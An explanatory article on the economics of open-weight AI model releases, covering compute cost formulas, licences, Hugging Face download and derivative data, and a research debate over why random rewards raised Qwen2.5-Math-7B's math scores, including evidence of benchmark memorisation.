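# Who benefits from publicly released AI model weights: researchers, hosting companies and rival developers

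## What a weight release contains and what it costs to use

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained weights and then run, study or alter them, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code used to make the model.

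Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, credits Meta with popularising the release of model weights through its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek with drawing new attention to it through R1 in early 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Who benefits from a release depends on what the download contains and what its users must still pay for.

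### What the download holds and what it lacks

In spring 2026 the chip maker Nvidia published a fairly generous package, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Nvidia trained the model in stages. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, and then reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Nvidia released the weights from the end of pretraining and from the end of all training. The earlier version can serve as a base model, which is a model that somebody trains further or compresses to make another, called a derivative. Nvidia made some derivatives itself by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The finished model comes in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit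 versions. The package also includes the training recipe, part of the data, and a model that Nvidia used to score answers during training.

Developers who release weights usually publish neither the training code nor the datasets, according to Bengio and colleagues. Meta's Llama releases, for example, contain code for running the models but not for training them. Most releases therefore leave out the text the model learned from, the software that filtered and mixed this text, and the record of failed experiments. Someone who downloads such a model can test how well it answers a question but cannot find out whether the question was in its training data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

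This is why "open-weight" and "open-source" are different terms, although companies and politicians often swap them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires a model's parameters, including the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* allow a developer who cannot share the data to provide only the description, and they do not require that outsiders be able to reproduce the model exactly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the definition requires.

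Models vary in how much of them is released. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, reports that Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed on the day it published the open-weight Muse Spark Open. Nemotron is somewhat more open than Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, treats it as the prime example of a release that includes much of a model's data but not all.

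Olmo 3 is an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its release includes the final weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the exact mix of text used for training, a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the code for data processing, training and testing, and the training logs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Instella-MoE, a newer release of the same kind, was trained on AMD's chips. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists saved weights from every major stage, along with the data mixtures and code. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters and Instella-MoE has 16 billion, against 816 billion for Muse Spark Open, so a user who wants full disclosure has to accept a much smaller model.

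### Paying once and paying per token

The cost of running or training a released model depends on how many operations it performs per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains in an appendix that each token passing through a model requires one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, needs only this forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much work, or 4 more operations. Kaplan and colleagues arrived at the total of 6 per parameter per training token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it, for instance in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

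The words "in use" matter because many large models today, including Nemotron 3 Super, are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, process each token. Nemotron's expert layers each contain 512 small networks and send each token to 22 of them, so 12.7 billion of the model's 120.6 billion parameters are active at a time. The number of operations therefore depends on the active parameters, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, applies the formula this way. The memory required depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may go to any expert and the machine has to keep all of them ready.

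| Cost | Formula | Nemotron 3 Super | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × active parameters × training tokens | 6 × 12.7 billion × 25 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations | Nvidia, once |
| Inference | 2 × active parameters, per token | 2 × 12.7 billion ≈ 25 billion operations | Whoever runs the model, for every token |
| Memory for the weights, in bytes | total parameters × bits ÷ 8 | 241 GB at 16 bits, 121 GB at 8 bits, 60 GB at 4 bits | Whoever runs the model, for as long as it runs |

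Based on the figures in the table, pretraining took as many operations as inference on 75 trillion tokens. A company serving a trillion tokens a month would take more than six years to use that many operations.

Nvidia's report gives no price for the run, but Olmo 3's training figures allow a rough estimate. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which by the formula is about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. This took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them, including crashes and restarts. At their assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $1.95 million. At the same cost per operation, Nemotron's pretraining would cost about $3.5 million. The true figure could be some way higher, because mixtures of experts carry overheads that the formula leaves out, or lower, because Nvidia did most of the arithmetic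 in a cheaper 4-bit format.

A few million dollars is far below the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop, partly because leading models are larger and partly because development involves more than the final training run. The Olmo team puts the cost of its whole 56-day effort at $2.75 million, but this mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models. The 56 days included some trial and error: four parallel runs to choose one fine-tuning setting, repeated tests of intermediate versions, and at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to unstable machines. Someone who downloads the weights avoids all of this work and the final run, but doesn't learn which ideas the developer tried and dropped.

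Adapting the model costs very little by comparison. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a derivative of Nemotron 3 Super whose training material includes Welsh legislation, proceedings of the Welsh parliament and conversations in Welsh. The whole mixture is about 712 million tokens, one 35,000th of what Nvidia used for pretraining, and most of it is records of work at a computer terminal, not Welsh text. At the Olmo rate, the computation for a single pass through this material would cost around $100. A real project costs more because people have to gather the data, rent enough chips to hold the model and test the result, but the saving is still very large.

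More intensive ways to change a model include continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on a large body of new text, often from one field, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia used both for its October 2026 successor. The company distilled from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model over a trillion tokens, then, among other steps, continued pretraining on Indian languages.

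Anyone who downloads a model still has to pay for inference, which means running it. At the Olmo rate, a million tokens from Nemotron 3 Super would need about five cents' worth of arithmetic. The real cost is higher, partly because chips that answer a single user quickly spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. A company with many simultaneous customers can share each fetch among them, but a lone user cannot. The formula also omits attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more arithmetic as the text grows longer. OpenAI's researchers put attention at under 10% of the total for most models in 2020, but models then worked with short texts, and Nemotron 3 Super accepts up to a million tokens at once.

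Memory limits who can run a model. Nvidia's 4-bit format adds a small scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the 60 GB in the table to about 68, and Nvidia ran this version on a single data-centre chip. The 16-bit version would fill three H100s and need part of a fourth. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as one that people can run at home, on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. By the formula, the weights take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits, so they fit only if compressed to 8 bits (816 GB) or fewer.

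In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. Security and compliance came next at 26%, then maintenance at 24%. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to poor tooling rather than weaker models.

### What the licence allows

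A model's licence determines whether people who download the weights may use them commercially. Permissive licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. The two common ones, both borrowed from ordinary software, are the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, and Apache 2.0, which adds an explicit grant of patent rights and covers gpt-oss and many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other licences are permissive only for companies below a certain size. Companies that sell inference on Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass $20 million in revenue, and Kimi K3 has a similar clause. Non-commercial licences allow only research and private use. Meta released the first LLaMA under one in February 2023, then permitted commercial use of Llama 2 five months later. Some developers add further conditions,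 such as a "Built with Llama" label or a list of forbidden uses. Lambert, who helped to build the Olmo models, does not count any of these custom licences as open-source, and points out that many of their terms have never come before a court.

### Who might gain

Costs differ by user. Researchers need to inspect and modify a model, usually at modest scale, so downloading the weights saves them nearly all the expense. Developers who make adapted copies skip pretraining but pay for their own data and fine-tuning. Product companies build a model into something they sell, such as a coding tool, and can run it themselves or buy access from a host. A host, or inference provider, runs models on its own or rented chips and sells access to them. It has no training costs to recover, and it earns the difference between what it charges for tokens and what it spends on chips. Hosts start competing immediately,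 and Meta named seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release.

Rival model developers can start from the published weights, or reuse the design and data to train their own model. Chip makers sell hardware to all the other groups that benefit from released weights, so Nvidia has a reason to give models away.

The benefit to the developer releasing the weights is the least obvious, because it paid for the training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Krywko that the developer can still sell access and subscriptions. Chan also thinks that a company short of chips can reach more users when others run its model. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

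Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, to measure how business is divided among companies. If four hosts download the same weights and each has 25% of the market, the index is 2,500. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the index is 5,200, a difference that counting the hosts would not show.

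## Who downloads and adapts open weights: the Hugging Face record

Developers who release weights usually upload them to Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. Each model has a page with its files, a description called a model card, and tags for details such as its licence, languages and base model. Anyone can upload, so the site holds Meta's and Alibaba's own models and many derivatives from universities, start-ups and hobbyists. Hugging Face has recorded downloads since June 2020. Researchers can see in these records who uploaded each model but not who downloaded it, so they have to infer what users want from the models people download and the derivatives people upload.

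### How to count a download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed weekly model downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of them work at the company, and the team used its internal logs because the public site shows only the last 30 days of downloads for each model. They left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads, about 2.2 billion. The data cover language models, image generators, speech recognisers and embedding models, which turn text or pictures into lists of numbers that software can search and compare.

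Software makes many of the downloads automatically. Programmers often set up tests that load a small model whenever someone changes the code. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download Meta's OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses for anything else.

To limit this effect, the team counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. For its main results, it also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because better models usually exist by then and much of the remaining traffic is automatic. But a test that runs every day on a new model can still add 365 downloads in a year, and the age limit excludes downloads by people who deliberately keep using an older model. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Removing the limit gave much more weight to old embedding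 models. With both the six-month and one-year limits, concentration among developers fell until 2024 and rose again in 2025.

### From three companies to thousands of uploaders

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40–60% of downloads, largely for embedding models such as Google's BERT. Longpre and colleagues calculated the HHI for developers and for countries on a scale of 0 to 1. They report 2021 values of around 0.3 and 0.6 but don't make clear which is which. The developer value must be the 0.3, because the HHI can't exceed the largest single share and no developer had 60% of downloads. An HHI of 0.3 is equivalent to 3,000 on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000.

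The concentration index fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022. Thousands of people made and uploaded small add-ons for it, often to imitate an artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%, and by 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI had only a marginal share. Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen were gaining share. Together they had 14% of downloads in the year to August.

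Among accounts that uploaded new models that year, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. It republishes other developers' language models in compressed form for personal computers. Comfy, which repackages image and video models, had 5.4%, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, had 2.6%. Together, these three intermediaries had nearly a quarter of downloads, compared with 4.6% for Qwen's own account.

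The published shares allow a rough estimate of the index for that year. The squared shares of the ten largest uploaders add up to about 460. The other uploaders had 46.6% between them, and none had more than 2.2%, so their squared shares add at most about 100. The index was therefore between 460 and 570, far below the 3,000 of 2021. This calculation credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. Some of the team's charts instead credit the developer of the original base model, which would move lmstudio-community's share to the companies whose models it copies and probably raise the index.

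Intermediaries are popular because developers release models too large for most people's machines. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but a few very large models account for most of that increase. The median grew only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads still went to models that almost any laptop can run.

Other people do nearly all the work of converting Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published in August 2026, gives a total of 28,531 such conversions, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. The other conversions bring Qwen to more users at no cost to Alibaba, although Alibaba earns nothing directly from them.

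### Qwen as the usual base model

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, excluding embedding models and image generators. It counts every request for a model's files as a download, including repeat requests from the same user, which is a looser definition than Longpre's team used. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones.

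By this measure Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million cumulative downloads to Llama's 476 million. In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives, up from 1% in January 2024, while Meta's share was 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Lambert and Brand excluded plain format conversions such as GGUF files, so the 69% refers mainly to models that somebody trained further.

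Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters received 33.8% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and all models under 10 billion received about three quarters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits, so people can run and fine-tune it on a single good graphics card. Alibaba releases many models in this range. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

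Figures from August 2026 suggest the lead has grown, though Alibaba exaggerates it. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported the company's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this claim with Hugging Face's report from the day before, which counted 2.045 billion downloads so far in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. Some of the gap could come from Alibaba's own download site, ModelScope, which Hugging Face does not count.

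Even the lower figure is more than twice Lambert and Brand's total for March. Downloads were growing quickly, but the two counts probably also cover different sets of models.

Hugging Face's report also has figures for Google and Meta, which are enough for a small example of the HHI. It treats the three companies as the whole market:

| Developer | Downloads in 2026, to August | Share | Share squared |
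|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 76.0% | 5,779 |
| Google | 418 million | 15.5% | 241 |
| Meta | 227 million | 8.4% | 71 |
| Total | 2,690 million | 100% | HHI ≈ 6,090 |

Using Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads would raise the index to about 6,940. The choice of market makes a bigger difference. If the market also included many small developers with another billion downloads between them, Alibaba's share would drop to 55% and the index to about 3,240, even though Qwen's downloads hadn't changed. This is partly why Qwen can dominate among language models while the index for the whole site stays low.

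Cumulative derivative counts are less concentrated than the latest monthly figures. Google's models have 82,506 derivatives, more than half as many as Qwen's, according to Hugging Face's report as quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth ranks third. It is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. People uploaded roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. This steady rate suggests that developers keep using Qwen for ordinary work and don't just try each new release.

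### What a download count misses

DeepSeek is much more prominent by tokens served than by downloads. Lambert and Brand report 128 million cumulative downloads of its models as of January 2026, a fraction of Qwen's total. They also obtained data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to model hosts and counts the tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, and the company still had 31.1% in January 2026, more than any other developer.

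The difference comes from model size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each its weights need the memory of at least nine Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most who want R1 pay a host to run it. The host downloads the files once, copies them to its own servers and may then serve customers for months. If it handles a billion tokens a day for a month, Hugging Face records one download for 30 billion tokens. A student who downloads a small Qwen model on ten different days and generates a thousand tokens each time adds ten downloads for 10,000 tokens.

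Use on OpenRouter, where customers pay hosts to run models, does not always match downloads or adaptation. Meta's share of OpenRouter tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026. Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, but its downloads were not comparably high.

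OpenRouter's figures also have gaps. Lambert and Brand had data for only the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's zero means that no Llama model made the top ten. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they thought its users and models were too limited a sample, skewed towards models that people cannot easily reach through another service. DeepSeek's 75.6% is therefore good evidence that hosts found customers for its models, but a poor estimate of its share of all open-model use.

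Companies that run a model on their own machines are even harder to count. A bank might download a model once and let thousands of employees use it, and cloud companies often keep their own copies for customers. Hugging Face records at most the first download in each case.

Small models have the opposite problem, because automated software inflates their numbers. The most downloaded model on the site is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that many search programs load automatically. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire, about three quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and models above 100 billion for 1%. Friedman warns in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* against treating these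 figures as shares of computing spending, since a download only shows that somebody fetched the files. A single request to a model like R1 can take far more computation than many requests to a small embedding model.

Lambert and Brand try to correct for size by comparing each model only with others in its size class. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads after a given number of days by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age:

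Relative adoption = downloads of the model ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model

Seven days after release, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads, compared with about 24,000 for the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of about 7. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days. These two American models did very well in their size class, which is easy to miss in download totals that include many small Qwen models. The score is still based on downloads, so it doesn't measure how much each copy is used.

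Estimates of national shares vary just as widely. Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the previous year in its spring report, while Longpre and colleagues give 17.1% for the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the United States at 15.8%. The estimates cover different periods and may also count downloads differently, since AI World points out that Hugging Face's public figures include repeat downloads by the same user. Longpre's team also assigned countries only to organisations with a known headquarters. Models uploaded by individuals and international online groups made up 57.6% of downloads in its data, and some of the models they upload are copies of Chinese ones.

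### The Granite family tree

Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because making one takes some effort. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the base-model tags on 1.86 million models to draw family trees that link each parent model to the models people made from it.

One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree contained IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many of them from outside developers. Five fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantised copies were made directly from the original. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, and one had far more descendants than the other. The tree had reached five generations when the researchers collected their data.

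Quantised copies mostly go to people who want to run a model, while developers who want to train it further tend to start from a fine-tuned version. A base model's influence can therefore depend on one or two derivatives made by others. IBM did not have to pay for the later generations of derivatives, but it had little control over them.

About 15% of the fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues examined list a different licence from their parent model, usually a less restrictive one. For instance, models under Google's Gemma licence often have derivatives listed under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Google's restrictions on use. Listing a new licence does not cancel the original terms, so some of these uploaders may be breaching them. A company that builds a product on such a derivative could also break the original developer's rules without knowing it.

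Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Uploaders choose the language tags, so a model tagged as English may still handle other languages. Even so, the pattern suggests most people who adapt open models do so for English-speaking users, even when the base model was multilingual.

Derivatives are also less thoroughly documented. Their model cards are on average about half as long as those of their parent models, and around 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. The original models have also become less transparent. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

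The trees are incomplete because uploaders fill in the base-model tag themselves and some leave it blank. They also omit any model that a company fine-tunes for its own product and keeps private.

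## Researchers: what Qwen and other open models made it possible to test

Download records don't show what people do with a model, but researchers usually name the models they used and describe the experiment in their papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that, among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. This share has risen steadily, and Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek account for the recent growth. Use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026.

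Much of the growth comes from within China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Some researchers in the US and China use models from the other country. WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found Qwen in over 60 papers by US authors and Llama in over 100 from Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*.

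Closed models are still common in research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counts 20,575 papers that use at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which is 47.8% of its sample from the era of large language models. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of those papers. In 3,625 papers the model is listed as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, so a reader who wants to repeat the work may not know which one to use.

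### What a paid service does not allow

Customers of a paid service send text and get text back. This is enough to study how well a model translates, for example. Researchers with the weights can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it answers, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. They can retrain the model by any method, including one they expect to fail. If the developer has published several versions from different points in training, they can find out when during training an ability appeared.

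Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later, because a downloaded model keeps working. Once OpenAI withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer check results that depended on it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the information available about a model determines which scientific conclusions it can support, and criticizes researchers for often choosing a model without examining or recording their reasons.

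### Random rewards that improved Qwen

A dispute over Qwen shows most of these uses. It concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program awards 1 point if the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Developers have used this method to build DeepSeek-R1 and other models that reason at length before answering.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested what happens when the points have little or nothing to do with the right answer. Their main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. They trained it with a popular method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the software scores each one against the rest of the group:

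Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 answers earn a point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the four has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other twelve has −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others.

The team changed the rule for awarding points and kept the training questions and all other settings the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

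| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a wrong answer that the model tends to give | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

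Rewarding answers at random therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's Olmo 2, and made some of them worse. Olmo 2 improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen already did and the other models did not. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up its output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, against 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%.

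To check whether the code was a cause or a side effect, the team made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered a similarly sized Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, the format reward stopped helping Qwen when answers containing Python could no longer earn a point. The incorrect reward still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can be only part of the explanation.

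It is also unclear how coin tosses could favour code, or anything else, since the average advantage of every answer over many tosses is zero. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a limit in GRPO that stops the software from changing a token's probability too much at once, usually by more than 20% of its old value. Random pushes cancel out inside this range, but at the edges their net effect is to push the probability back towards it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets pushed back from both sides. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit and only gets pushed upwards. Random rewards would then strengthen what the model already tended to do.

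### Had Qwen seen the test before?

A month later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a simpler explanation. Qwen might have memorized some MATH-500 problems and their solutions during pretraining, since they are widely available online. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it.

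| Test, first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The version of LiveMathBench in the table came out after Qwen2.5. A model that was only good at predicting how problems continue should have done well on both sets, so the gap is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. Given only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 39.2% of cases.

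Wu and colleagues then retrained the model on arithmetic it could not have seen. Their program generated random expressions with up to 20 steps, and they trained the model on the 5-step and 10-step problems. The answers often had many decimal places, which made an exact match almost impossible, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily. Random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable gain, and when the team reversed the correct reward, the model quickly got worse.

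They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when a question is in the standard chat format, because Alibaba never trained this version on conversations. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in the original result only restored what the model could already do without that format. Random and incorrect rewards still improved its score on MATH-500, so the format doesn't explain all of the gain.

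Other researchers have found similar problems with starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised tests. They argue that a retrained model should at least outscore the original model prompted with a few worked examples. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that researchers often give the retrained model more attempts per question than the original, and that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when both get the same number.

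### The replies: clipping, memory and Olmo's early versions

Later work challenged both explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the clipping limit affected about one token in a thousand. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which makes clipping an unlikely source of the big gains. The model often still improved when they switched clipping off. Shao and colleagues had seen no such improvement in their main runs without clipping, but performance in repeat runs rose or fell by chance.

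Chen's team also got gains from random rewards on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and concluded that neither Qwen nor contamination was essential. The Llama result is weaker evidence about contamination than it looks, because the team says that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500. The team also notes that a smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the test too, did not improve as much. This suggests that contamination is not enough for a large gain, but it could still be necessary.

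They prefer an explanation based on how good the model already is. Suppose it writes G answers to a question and c of them are correct. With coin-toss rewards, the expected loss of useful signal, compared with correct rewards, is:

Expected loss = c × (G − c) ÷ G

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so it is smaller for a model that is usually right than for one that is right half the time. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct, so it cannot explain by itself why weak models do badly. Chen and colleagues add that, for a strong model, more of the loss comes from correct answers that receive no point than from wrong answers that receive one.

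In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to contamination and looked for the memorised answers inside the model. They could start quickly because they had the weights of both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that Shao's team had retrained with spurious rewards. They collected questions that the model answered incorrectly before this retraining and correctly after it, then copied internal activity from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see which layers brought back the correct answers. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, which seem to trigger recall of a stored answer.

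When the researchers put the original weights back into part of those three layers, accuracy on the suspect MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a comparison group from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. They also built a detector that reads layer 19 and weakens 50 of its neurons whenever a question appears to set off a memorised answer. It reacted to 79 of 128 suspect MATH-500 questions, and the number the model answered correctly fell from 128 to 109. It did not react to any of 130 questions from two newer tests.

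This is good evidence that some of Qwen's gain came from memory, since the intervention changed results on old tests but not on new ones. But 109 of the 128 answers remained after the intervention. Yan and colleagues think the memorised answers are partly stored elsewhere in the model, which would explain this, though the remaining gains could also have another cause.

The most recent reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute, publishes far more than the final weights. The researchers took versions of the model that the institute had saved during training and gave each one the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems.

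| Olmo 2 version | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | Not stated | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens, end of the main stage | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | 13.5% | Not stated | 26.8 points |

In the last stage of pretraining, the Allen Institute switched from mostly web text to a selected mixture with more task-specific material. Random rewards began to work shortly after the switch. Since the test problems were new, the model could not have memorised their answers, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

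The effect was inconsistent, however. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four scored much lower. Across twelve versions from the final stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This variation brings the result closer to that of Wu and colleagues, who also saw unstable training with random rewards on new arithmetic.

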